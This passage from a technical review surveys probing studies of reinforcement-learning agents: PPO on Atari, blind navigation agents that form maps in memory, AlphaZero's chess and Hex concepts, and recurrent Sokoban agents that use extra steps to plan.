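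The main comparison left out networks trained on reward because the benchmark was meant to evaluate ways of learning about images without it, including the researchers' own method, ST-DIM. The only network trained by reinforcement learning appears in an appendix and comes from agents trained on 50 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that learns a policy and a state value. The table gives average F1 scores on frames from games played by a trained PPO agent.

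| Network | What it learned from | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | – | 0.11 |
| PPO agent | Reward | 0.27 |
| Untrained network | Nothing | 0.38 |
| Variational autoencoder | Compressing and reconstructing frames | 0.38 |
| Pixel prediction | Predicting the next frame | 0.54 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | Matching the present to later frames | 0.56 |
| ST-DIM | Matching patches of consecutive frames | 0.62 |
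| Supervised network | The correct labels | 0.78 |

Training on reward made the game variables harder to decode than they were from an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network scored higher in 20 of the 22 games and tied in Asteroids. The PPO agent's network scored higher only in Tennis, by 0.66 to 0.25.

Part of the gap comes from games that the agent never learned to play. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored no points, and its network had an F1 of 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the untrained network. Excluding the five games in which the agent's average score was zero or negative narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Over the other 17 games, the average F1 works out to 0.26 for the PPO agent and 0.35 for the untrained network.

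In Pong, the agent won by an average of 21 points, the largest margin the game allows, yet the probe's F1 on its network was 0.09, about the same as the 0.10 on the untrained network. An agent can't win every point without responding to the ball, so information about the ball must reach its output in some form. The probe may be poorly suited to detecting it, because a 256-way classifier is scored as equally wrong whether it places the ball one pixel from its true position or on the other side of the screen.

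The network may also have kept only the difference between the ball's height and the paddle's, rather than the two positions. If the ball is 10 pixels above the paddle, the paddle should usually go up, wherever on the screen they are. A layer that retained only this difference would support good play but predict either position poorly. This is a guess about Pong, but it fits the probed layer's role in the network. The layer feeds the policy and the state value directly, and PPO's training doesn't reward it for retaining information that neither of them needs.

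Anand and colleagues call the PPO result a first attempt that needs thorough investigation with other policies and models. They tested one algorithm with one network size, and gave it one frame at a time instead of the four that Atari agents commonly receive.

### What has followed on Atari

Few researchers seem to have taken up that invitation. Published probes of DQN or PPO agents for game variables are still rare, and more recent work on Atari has mostly addressed other questions.

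Two papers examine agents whose convolutional layers keep their random starting weights throughout training. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes such agents for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. The random layers turn each stack of four frames into 3,136 numbers, and PPO trains only the layers above them. The Pong agent analysed in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reached expert level with three active units in its first trained layer. Together, the three units predicted the agent's value estimate with an R² of 0.993. One of them varied with the value estimate but carried almost no information about whether the agent would go up, go down or stay put. Disabling that unit cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4.

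This agent helps explain why probes score highly on untrained networks. Its random layers preserve enough information about the screen for expert play, so a probe can decode visible variables from them even though they have learned nothing. The first trained layer reduces thousands of numbers to three, from which the value can be computed almost exactly. This is close to what the hidden-layer reading predicts, but the evidence comes from one training run on a simple game.

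*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports probes of IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate a game, in Breakout and Pong. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND. These figures aren't comparable to the PPO agent's F1 of 0.09, because R², unlike F1, gives credit for near misses. Both networks also learned by predicting the game, so we would expect them to encode the ball's position well.

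### Agents that cannot see the walls

Decoding a variable that is missing from the agent's current observation requires an agent with memory. An early example is *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In one experiment, the agent saw only part of a traffic scene. After training the agent, the researchers fitted a decoder to its current observation and memory, which reconstructed the whole screen, including cars that had left the agent's view. In Breakout, the memory's activations correlated with the ball's velocity.

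*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), the most thorough study of this kind, trained agents without a camera or sense of touch to cross simulated copies of real houses. The agent receives the coordinates of a goal and senses only its own movement, which the simulator uses to track its position and heading relative to where it started. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Since every episode has its own coordinate system, the agent's position doesn't reveal which house it is in.

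The agent's network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with a memory of 3,072 numbers. Training was model-free and used a version of PPO. The reward at each step was the reduction in the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal, minus a small time penalty, plus 2.5 for stopping in the right place. Because the route depends on the walls, the agent has to learn something about them to estimate the reward well. It receives no reward signal after training.

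In 18 houses it had never entered, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, but its routes were well short of ideal. It scored 62.9% on a measure that multiplies success by route efficiency, while another study's agent, which had a depth camera, scored 83.0%. Wijmans and colleagues also tested a simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way. Even with an oracle choosing which way to turn at each wall, the rule scored only 46%.

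Rebuilding the agent's memory from only the last k observations tested how far back the memory reached. When k was 1, the agent almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 metres on average. This figure is imprecise because the agent never had a shortened memory in training. But agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 steps also performed worse than the original.

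A collision is the simplest thing such an agent could infer, because if it tries to move forward and its position barely changes, something is in the way. A linear probe on the memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, and another that used only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% from random guessing, which overstates the probe's advantage if collisions are rare.

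### Decoding a map from memory

Wijmans and colleagues then tried to recover a floor plan. At the end of each episode, they passed the agent's memory to a separate network, the decoder, which marked each cell of a grid as free or blocked. The decoder made predictions only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had been. Neither the decoder nor the agent had trained on the test houses.

They scored the maps by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The average was 32.5%. If both regions covered 100 cells, about 49 would overlap. As a control, they moved an untrained agent along the same paths and decoded its memory the same way, which gave 12.5%, or about 22 cells.

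That control matters because the decoder is far larger than a linear probe and learns how houses are usually laid out. For instance, when an agent has followed one wall, the decoder often draws a parallel one to make a corridor. Some of each map therefore comes from the decoder, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge. But a decoder trained on the untrained agent's memory could learn the same regularities and had the same paths to work from, so the 20-point difference comes from what training added to the memory.

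A second experiment tested whether the memory helps an agent navigate. After one agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent, which then travelled from the same start to the same goal. They had trained the second agent with reinforcement learning to use inherited memories. It scored 85.0% on the efficiency measure, 13 points more than agents that began with an empty memory or one from an untrained agent. It did equally well when sent from the goal back to the start. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor the first agent had never touched, though on average it stayed within about half a metre of the old path.

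Wijmans and colleagues found that the agent's memory is selective. They trained decoders to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and the decoders did worse for positions on what they call excursions, stretches of path that go out and roughly loop back. By the end of an episode, the agent had largely forgotten the parts of its path that did not help it reach the goal. Future positions were harder to decode than past ones. A decoder could beat chance ten steps ahead, but it could not predict that the agent would have to turn back, presumably because the agent could not predict this either.

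Whether a map appears depends on the task. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes there but never succeeded anywhere else. It could store what it needed to know about that house in its weights, much as a table of action values would. An agent that must navigate hundreds of houses cannot do this and has to collect information as it goes.

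Wijmans and colleagues also repeated the decoding with an agent that had a depth camera. The trained agent's maps were slightly worse than the untrained agent's by intersection over union (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by an accuracy measure that weights free and blocked cells equally (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that the camera gave the agent an easier solution than building a map. An agent that can look at a wall whenever it needs to has less reason to remember it, which may also partly explain why the PPO agents' layers contained so little of what was on the screen.

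Wijmans and colleagues note three limits of their study: houses are unusually regular, the agent's movements were free of noise, and the experiments do not explain how the network builds its map. Later research has concentrated on the last problem, mainly in Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) groups their study with others that find representations without analysing the algorithm that uses them, and attempts such an analysis through the network's weights. Bush and colleagues instead changed the activations they had decoded.

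### Reading out hunger and sickness

The blind agents output a policy and a state value, whereas the agent in *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification* (Cho, Lee and Yoon, 2021) computes action values. At each step it receives a picture of a handwritten digit, which stands for a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and it can stay, run or eat. The reward is 1 for every step that it survives. Two variables, called hunger and sickness, run from 0 to 1, and the agent dies if either reaches 1. These variables affect the reward only through how long the agent survives, so for this agent they are facts about the world rather than motives, despite their names.

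The agent receives the true values of hunger and sickness only at the first step and has to keep track of them itself after that. Suppose it starts with hunger at 0.30 and sickness at 0.20. Running adds 0.15 to hunger and 0.10 to sickness, which gives 0.45 and 0.30. Staying put at the next step adds 0.05 to hunger and takes 0.05 from sickness, which gives 0.50 and 0.25. If it then eats rotten food, hunger falls to 0 and sickness rises to 0.50.

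Over 200 test episodes, the agent's internal estimates had an average correlation of 0.977 with true hunger and 0.945 with true sickness. Cho and colleagues read these estimates directly from the network, without training a probe. They designed the agent's recurrent part to end in exactly two units, matching the number of hidden variables, and compared the output of those units with the true values. At the first step, the true hunger and sickness bypass the recurrent part and go straight into the part of the network that computes action values. From the second step on, the two units supply those inputs. The simplest way for the network to make the inputs work throughout an episode is for each unit to use the same scale as the true value it replaces.

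The design therefore explains much of why the two variables separated so neatly. An ordinary recurrent network might have spread them over hundreds of activations or mixed them together. The network still had to learn how each event and action changes the two variables, with the error in its action values as its only training signal.

The design also shows that the agent uses the information, which a probe usually doesn't show. The part that computes the action values receives nothing about the past except the output of those two units. An agent without access to hunger and sickness survived for fewer than 20 steps on average, while one that always received the true values survived for about 40. The agent that estimated them survived nearly as long as the one that received the true values. Because the recurrent part takes the last action as an input, it is in effect a small transition model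 for two variables, though Cho and colleagues checked it only on actions that the agent had taken.

The pictures provide a visible variable for comparison. Cho and colleagues arbitrarily assigned two digits to each category (predator, prey, rotten food and nothing), such as 6 and 7 for predators. The agent's convolutional layers compress each picture into four numbers, from which a linear classifier could identify the category with about 94% accuracy on new images. The layers had evidently learned to group digits by what they meant for survival.

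### What survives in the hidden layers

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) measured this kind of selection directly in recurrent networks learning action values in partially observable environments. For each unseen variable, an ideal observer would assign probabilities to its possible values based on everything observed so far. During training, the information that the networks' hidden states shared with these probabilities increased for variables that mattered for choosing the best action and decreased for those that did not.

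The PPO results on Atari may reflect the same process. If training on reward removes whatever does not help the agent choose, a trained network will have dropped many of the variables in the console's memory. This would explain the low scores without supporting the hidden-layer reading, under which the network drops even the facts that help it choose, or at least blends them into value so that they can't be recovered. Testing that reading on Atari would require probing DQN or PPO agents for variables that matter to play, with an untrained network and the agent's own outputs as baselines. Until that is done, visible variables provide little evidence against the hidden-layer reading, and the three-unit Pong agent provides a little in its favour.

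Decoding variables the agent cannot see gives much stronger evidence than decoding visible ones that hidden layers contain more than the current value and policy. The clearest example comes from blind navigation agents. Wijmans and colleagues decoded their maps at the end of an episode, when a successful agent is standing at its goal and about to stop. In every house, the correct state value is then about 2.5, the reward for stopping there, and the policy is to stop. Neither output should differ between an agent that walked through a narrow corridor and one that crossed an open room, yet the decoder could partly reconstruct which it had been. The memory therefore contains information about the house that the value at that moment does not. Cho and colleagues' agent provides similar evidence for action values, although its designers had set aside two units to hold the additional information.

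Reward still determines which facts the network retains. The blind agent retains the layout around its route but loses its detours, so its map reflects the task of getting across the house.

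## Chess and Hex concepts in AlphaZero's network

A chess position shows where every piece stands, but it doesn't directly show whether a player can capture the queen, whether mate is one move away or who is winning. A network has to compute these facts to use them. Researchers have looked for these concepts in the network of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and for comparable patterns in a version trained on the board game Hex. Almost all of them can be worked out from the current input, unlike the walls that the blind navigation agents had to remember.

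### What the network learns from

The network receives the current position and the seven before it, and outputs a policy p and a value v, which estimates the result of the game. It is not trained to predict the next position, so on its own it is model-free in this sense, although the search around it applies the exact rules of the game.

During training on chess, AlphaZero runs 800 search simulations before each move. The search uses the network to judge the positions it reaches and returns its own probability π for each move. Lovering and colleagues, who studied the Hex version, give the quantity that training minimises for each position:

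(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The result of the game, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the sum runs over the moves a. The first term trains the value to predict z, the second trains the policy to match the search, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small.

Suppose White has two promising moves, but one lets Black mate in reply. An agent trained from reward alone, such as DRC, would normally have to play the bad move and lose before learning to avoid it. AlphaZero's search can find the mate without making the move in the game. The search then gives the move a low probability π, and the network learns to give it a low probability p. The training target therefore includes information, derived by search from the rules, about moves that AlphaZero considered and rejected. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, observe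 that this "indirectly pushes the policy network to predict the consequences of its actions".

Finding a concept in this network therefore shows what a network can learn when an exact search corrects it at every move. DQN and DRC receive no such corrections. But AlphaZero trains without human games or concept labels, so nothing in its training directly favours the concepts that human players use.

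### Labels for 209 concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers wrote formulas for features such as mobility and king safety. These 93 concepts cover only 13 kinds of score, which Stockfish computes for White, for Black and for the difference between them, and for different phases of the game. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a side has a pinned knight.

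Their positions came from 100,000 human games. They used the same positions for every version of the network, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network. This was not true of the Sokoban probes that Bush and colleagues fitted during training.

The main part of the network has 20 blocks, each of which ends in 16,384 activations. For each concept, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each block at many checkpoints during a million training steps. For concepts that vary continuously, fitting a probe meant minimising

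mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term is a sparsity penalty that drives most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the activations. The score for these probes is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, measured on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so 90% accuracy gives a score of 0.8.

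The study used a probe on the raw input and a probe trained to predict random numbers as controls. The earliest checkpoint also serves as an untrained network for comparison.

The sparsity penalty makes the raw-input control easier to beat. One of the researchers' own concepts is the difference between the two sides' material, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This difference is an exact weighted sum of entries in the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could predict it perfectly from the input. The sparse probe could not predict it well until the network had trained. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network encodes the difference compactly. Their finding concerns how the network represents the information, since the input already contains it. The same penalty may account for some of the gap between input and hidden layers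 on other concepts.

### What became decodable, and where

Many concepts became easier to decode starting at about 32,000 training steps. For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² was above 0.75 by the tenth block. A second training run gave very similar results.

In the trained network, checks and possible queen captures became easier to decode over the first several blocks. This is partly because a 3x3 convolution combines each square only with its neighbours, so the network needs several blocks to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of a diagonal.

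The most interesting result concerns mate threats. The label is true when the opponent could give mate in one move if it were their turn. Accuracy on this concept rose throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the network performs at least a one-move look-ahead. Because the label is counterfactual and depends on how pieces move, decoding it is closer to finding part of a transition model than decoding AlphaZero's next move would be. However, the label covers only one kind of outcome, and the network had learned from a search that frequently encountered such mates.

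The researchers also found signs that the network computes moves without using labels in their analysis. They broke each block's activations down into 36 recurring patterns and displayed them on the board. One pattern in the third layer tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Patterns in the first layer showed diagonal moves of up to three squares. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

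Some concepts, including Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance, were easiest to decode from early blocks of the trained network, and accuracy dropped sharply in later blocks. Either the network uses this information and then discards it, or it re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. McGrath and colleagues point out that a map of the last layer alone would miss such information. This is a problem for the early maps of DQN's last hidden layer.

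Not every concept followed these patterns. Several pawn concepts were hard to decode anywhere, possibly because there are many pawns and the penalty discourages probes from reading many squares. Piece counts for one side were easy to decode from the input and from every block, whether or not the network was trained. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) interprets these results as showing that the bishop pair, which requires one bishop on light squares and another on dark, is clearest late in training and in the middle to late layers.

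### Facts and evaluations

McGrath and colleagues distinguish simple, objective concepts from those that involve judgement. Asking what makes each label correct helps when considering the two kinds together.

| Kind of concept | Examples | What makes the label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | A side is in check; a side can capture the queen | The position and the rules |
| Near-future fact | The opponent could give mate if it had the turn | The position and the rules, applied one move ahead |
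| Evaluation | King safety; Stockfish's total score | The position, the rules and weights chosen to help Stockfish win |

Suppose a simplified king-safety score subtracts 20 points for each enemy piece near the king and 30 for each missing pawn in front of it. A king with three attackers and no missing pawns scores −60, and so does a king with no attackers and two missing pawns. A probe that decodes −60 from the activations has recovered a number that combines these facts with their importance for winning, like the value of the two feeding places, but not the attackers or pawns themselves.

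Stockfish's total score is even closer to AlphaZero's own value, v, because both estimate who is winning. A probe could partly predict the total score from a layer that contained only v. McGrath and colleagues' controls don't include a probe on the network's outputs, so the r² of 0.75 doesn't show how much the layer contains beyond v.

The probe's largest errors suggest that it was partly decoding AlphaZero's own assessment of the position. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the capture. The activations here seem to combine a fact about the next move with an estimate of who is better off.

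If king safety and material are both decodable, the network may represent different sources of advantage separately. But each score still combines facts about the position with their value. If AlphaZero were instead rewarded for losing, the same queen captures and mate threats would exist, though a threat to mate AlphaZero would now be good for it. The king-safety score would be a poor guide, because its weights reflect what helps to win. Decoded facts about captures and mates are therefore evidence against the hidden-layer reading in a way that a decoded evaluation cannot be.

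### How the value output comes to depend on material

To see what drives v, McGrath and colleagues predicted it from concepts with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

where c lists the concept values for a position, w contains a weight for each, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had approached the conventional piece values.

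They then repeated this with six of Stockfish's scores. Material began to predict v at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Space, which measures safe squares in the centre, came late and had little weight. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared games between checkpoints. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and that king safety was the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000.

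This regression takes its concept values from Stockfish's formulas, which use the board and not the hidden activations. It shows which features of a position v varies with, but not whether the activations that a probe reads contribute to v.

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, and that the network may encode something that merely accompanies a concept. They also see no r² value between 0 and 1 at which a concept is definitely present. Low scores are ambiguous too. For example, a sparse probe might detect a possible queen capture only on the squares where it happens most often, even if the network encodes it everywhere.

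They also doubt that intervention would easily settle the matter. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so changing one concept changes another. Researchers could alter the activations instead of the position, but the result might be unlike anything the network normally produces, and its later computations might make no sense.

### Hex: using a concept before the network encodes it

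Lovering and colleagues studied a Hex agent on a 9-by-9 board, where the players take turns filling cells. The agent won 92% of its games as the first player against MoHex, a strong Hex program. They chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't cut the connection. Six others also help a player connect or block. The last two, dead cells and captured cells, are cells that neither player has a reason to fill.

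For each concept, the researchers generated 2,500 boards and trained linear probes to distinguish boards with the pattern from boards without it. The labels describe the current arrangement of pieces. A probe that detects a bridge may not detect the guarantee that makes the bridge useful, which depends on what would happen after each possible reply.

The 100 behavioural tests for each concept address the guarantee more directly. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two cells, and AlphaZero loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, AlphaZero could use all seven helpful concepts to win these test games, and the probes could decode all seven.

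For most concepts, AlphaZero began to improve on the behavioural tests before probes of its network began to improve. Moves chosen by the search also passed the tests earlier than moves chosen by the policy alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts and the network then learns them by learning to match the search. An agent with an exact model can therefore act on a concept that its network barely encodes, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what its network contains. The ladder concepts, which concern chains of forced moves along an edge, were an exception because probes could detect them easily from early on, probably because ladders can occur in fewer places.

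Dead and captured cells show a different gap between what the network represents and how it plays. Even at the end of training, AlphaZero made pointless moves in 25% of these tests, and the probes also did worse on these concepts. The loss function may explain this. It has no discount factor and rewards a slow win as much as a quick one, so a wasted move carries no penalty if the game is already won. In one position that AlphaZero was sure to win, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The network may therefore fail such a test even if it has the relevant information, because the reward doesn't favor using it.

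A pattern was easiest to decode from the final layers when completing it would win the game at once, and from the middle layers when it was useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the final layers encode decisive patterns best because these patterns bear directly on the choice of move, or because recognising them requires information from the whole board.

### Concepts taught to grandmasters

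Both of these studies could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones in chess. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had also examined. For each comparison, they sought a sparse vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations in the preferred and the worse line. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids.

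They first checked the method on known concepts. For the presence of particular pieces, the condition held for 99% of unseen examples in the last layer before the network divides into its policy and value outputs. It held for 98% and 95% in two layers of the value branch, which outputs only a single number. For Stockfish's scores, it held for 76%, 75% and 73% in the same three layers. A random vector would score about 50%. Facts about pieces can therefore still be read very close to the value output, but they are also visible in the input, and an untrained branch might preserve many of them too.

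Schut and colleagues also tested whether such vectors affect play. For chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, they shifted the network's activations slightly in the direction of each theme's vector. The network then solved more of the matching puzzles, and the gain was larger for vectors that had done better on unseen examples. Unlike the two earlier studies, this provides causal evidence, but for strategic themes rather than simple facts.

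The search for new concepts started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The first filter kept a candidate concept vector only if an earlier version of the network could learn from example positions to choose AlphaZero's moves in other positions with the same concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only vectors that fitted activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

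Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept (derived from the totals that Schut and colleagues report). They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

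| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters might also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style in general.

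In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this plan as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. The concept combines a description of the position with a plan for playing it because the method selects directions that distinguish good lines from bad ones. A direction that merely tracked AlphaZero's value could satisfy many of the same conditions, so these concepts, though they may be new to grandmasters, are poor candidates for descriptions that are separate from value.

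### Other chess networks

More recent concept studies often use networks trained differently from AlphaZero. *Playing Dumb* (2026) extracts 16,384 features from each of two layers of Maia-2 and compares them with 93 labelled chess concepts. Maia-2 was trained on human games, so any human concepts in it could come from that data. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) relates its approach to methods that propose verbal descriptions of how groups of examples differ and then score those descriptions.

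Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Poupart looked for features in Leela that distinguish its best lines from worse ones, much as Schut and colleagues had done. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines whether Leela's policy network looks ahead.

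*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) analyses a network with 270 million parameters that, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned from Stockfish's evaluations. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, but its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Schut and colleagues used only standard positions, so their results don't show how far AlphaZero's concepts depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces.

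## Decoding future moves and events

The rules of chess determine whether a mate threat exists, regardless of who is playing, but whether a Sokoban agent will push a box left off a certain square depends on what the agent does for the rest of the level. If a probe can decode a future event like this from hidden activations, the activations contain information about both the environment and the agent's policy. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from recurrent networks that play Sokoban.

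### Sokoban and the DRC(3,3) network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, but the player can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore can't be moved again, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be solved.

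Guez and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off one, and −0.01 for each step. These rewards can mislead a short-sighted agent, because pushing a box onto the nearest target earns 1 immediately, but the box may then block the only way to another box.

DRC(3,3) has three ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It updates each square's numbers using the current numbers for that square and its neighbours, with the same weights at every square.

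In each tick, the three layers update in order, and the third layer's output feeds back into the first at the next tick. The network runs three ticks per move, giving nine layer updates in sequence, and its memory carries over to the next move. Information about a particular square spreads to its neighbours at roughly one square per update. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, which spread at once but don't show where anything is. After the third tick, the network flattens the third layer's output and computes the policy and the state value from it.

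The agent's actor-critic training never compares the network's activations with a later board. The agent still learned quickly, solving 80% of test levels after 20 million steps, while none of the other networks that Guez and colleagues trained solved more than 25%. After a billion steps, it solved 99%, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent that simulates possible futures with a learned model of the environment. It trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

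Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach to planning, in which an agent plans if it generalises to new situations, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time to think. For Bush and colleagues, an agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate their predicted consequences and act on the result. They object that other mechanisms, such as complex learned rules of thumb, could produce the behaviour Guez and colleagues describe, so one can establish that an agent plans only by examining its network.

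### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time by forcing trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board stayed the same while the network kept updating its memory. The extra steps raised the success rate by about 5% on levels of medium difficulty, which the researchers had selected because a smaller DRC failed each of them ten times. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

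Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar effect. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. The extra steps seem to have helped by preventing greedy pushes that make the level unsolvable.

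The agent also gave itself extra time by sometimes walking in a circle, without touching a box, back to where it had started. *Pacing outside the box*, an account of this research for the Alignment Forum, calls this behaviour pacing. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so a step away and a step back reduced the agent's reward by 0.2. Finishing the level added 10. If we ignore discounting and the smaller rewards, those two steps increase the expected reward when they raise the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

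Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps of an episode. Forcing the agent to think for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another experiment, when the agent was about to begin a cycle, they made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then spent at least 30 steps following the path it would have taken after the cycle. This is good evidence that the agent gains time from most cycles, since walking in a circle and standing still have little in common besides the time they take.

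Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions of the agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these agents did so, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained, and the researchers accept that a small fraction may be accidental.

### Two labels for every square

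These experiments show that the network does something useful while the board is unchanged, but they don't show what. Bush and colleagues chose two variables that a network might compute if it were working out a route. One is the box-push direction introduced earlier, which is the direction the next box to leave a square will move. The other is the direction from which the agent will next enter a square. It is also "never" if the agent won't enter the square again in the episode.

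This example level is small enough to work through by hand. It has an open 3-by-3 grid, with columns a to c from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. The agent starts at a1, the box is at b2 and the target is at c3. The other three boxes are already on targets elsewhere.

The agent can finish in five moves by going up, right, down, right and up. The second move pushes the box from b2 to c2, and the fifth pushes it from c2 to c3. It can also finish in five moves by going right, up, left, up and right, which pushes the box from b2 to b3 and then to c3. These are the labels at the start of the level for each solution:

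| Square | Box push (up first) | Agent enters from (up first) | Box push (right first) | Agent enters from (right first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | never | below | never | right |
| a3 | never | never | never | below |
| b1 | never | above | never | left |
| b2 | right | left | up | below |
| b3 | never | never | right | left |
| c1 | never | left | never | never |
| c2 | up | below | never | never |
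| a1 and c3 | never | never | never | never |

The labels change as the agent moves. If it goes up first, then after two moves it stands on b2 and the box is on c2. The box-push label for b2 becomes "never", because no box will leave that square again. The label for c2 remains "up".

Both solutions have the same board and rules, so which set of labels is correct depends only on the agent's choice. Bush and colleagues' agent sampled its moves during training, but afterwards it always made the move with the highest logit, so it would carry out only one of the solutions. Both variables are therefore own-policy predictions. If the target moved to a2, the agent would have to push the box left off b2. Neither set of labels includes a push to the left, so neither would help the agent find the new solution. A transition model would also cover that push.

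The labels still depend on how the environment works. "Right" at b2 and "up" at c2 together describe a path that takes the box to the target, and the box can follow it only because a moving agent pushes the box ahead of it. A network that computes correct labels for new levels must have learned some of the consequences of pushing, at least for the moves it tends to make.

### How well the probes did

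For both variables, Bush and colleagues trained the 1x1 and 3x3 linear probes described earlier. Averaging the F1 scores that they report for the five classes gives these macro F1 scores:

| Probe reads | Agent entry, 1x1 | Agent entry, 3x3 | Box push, 1x1 | Box push, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
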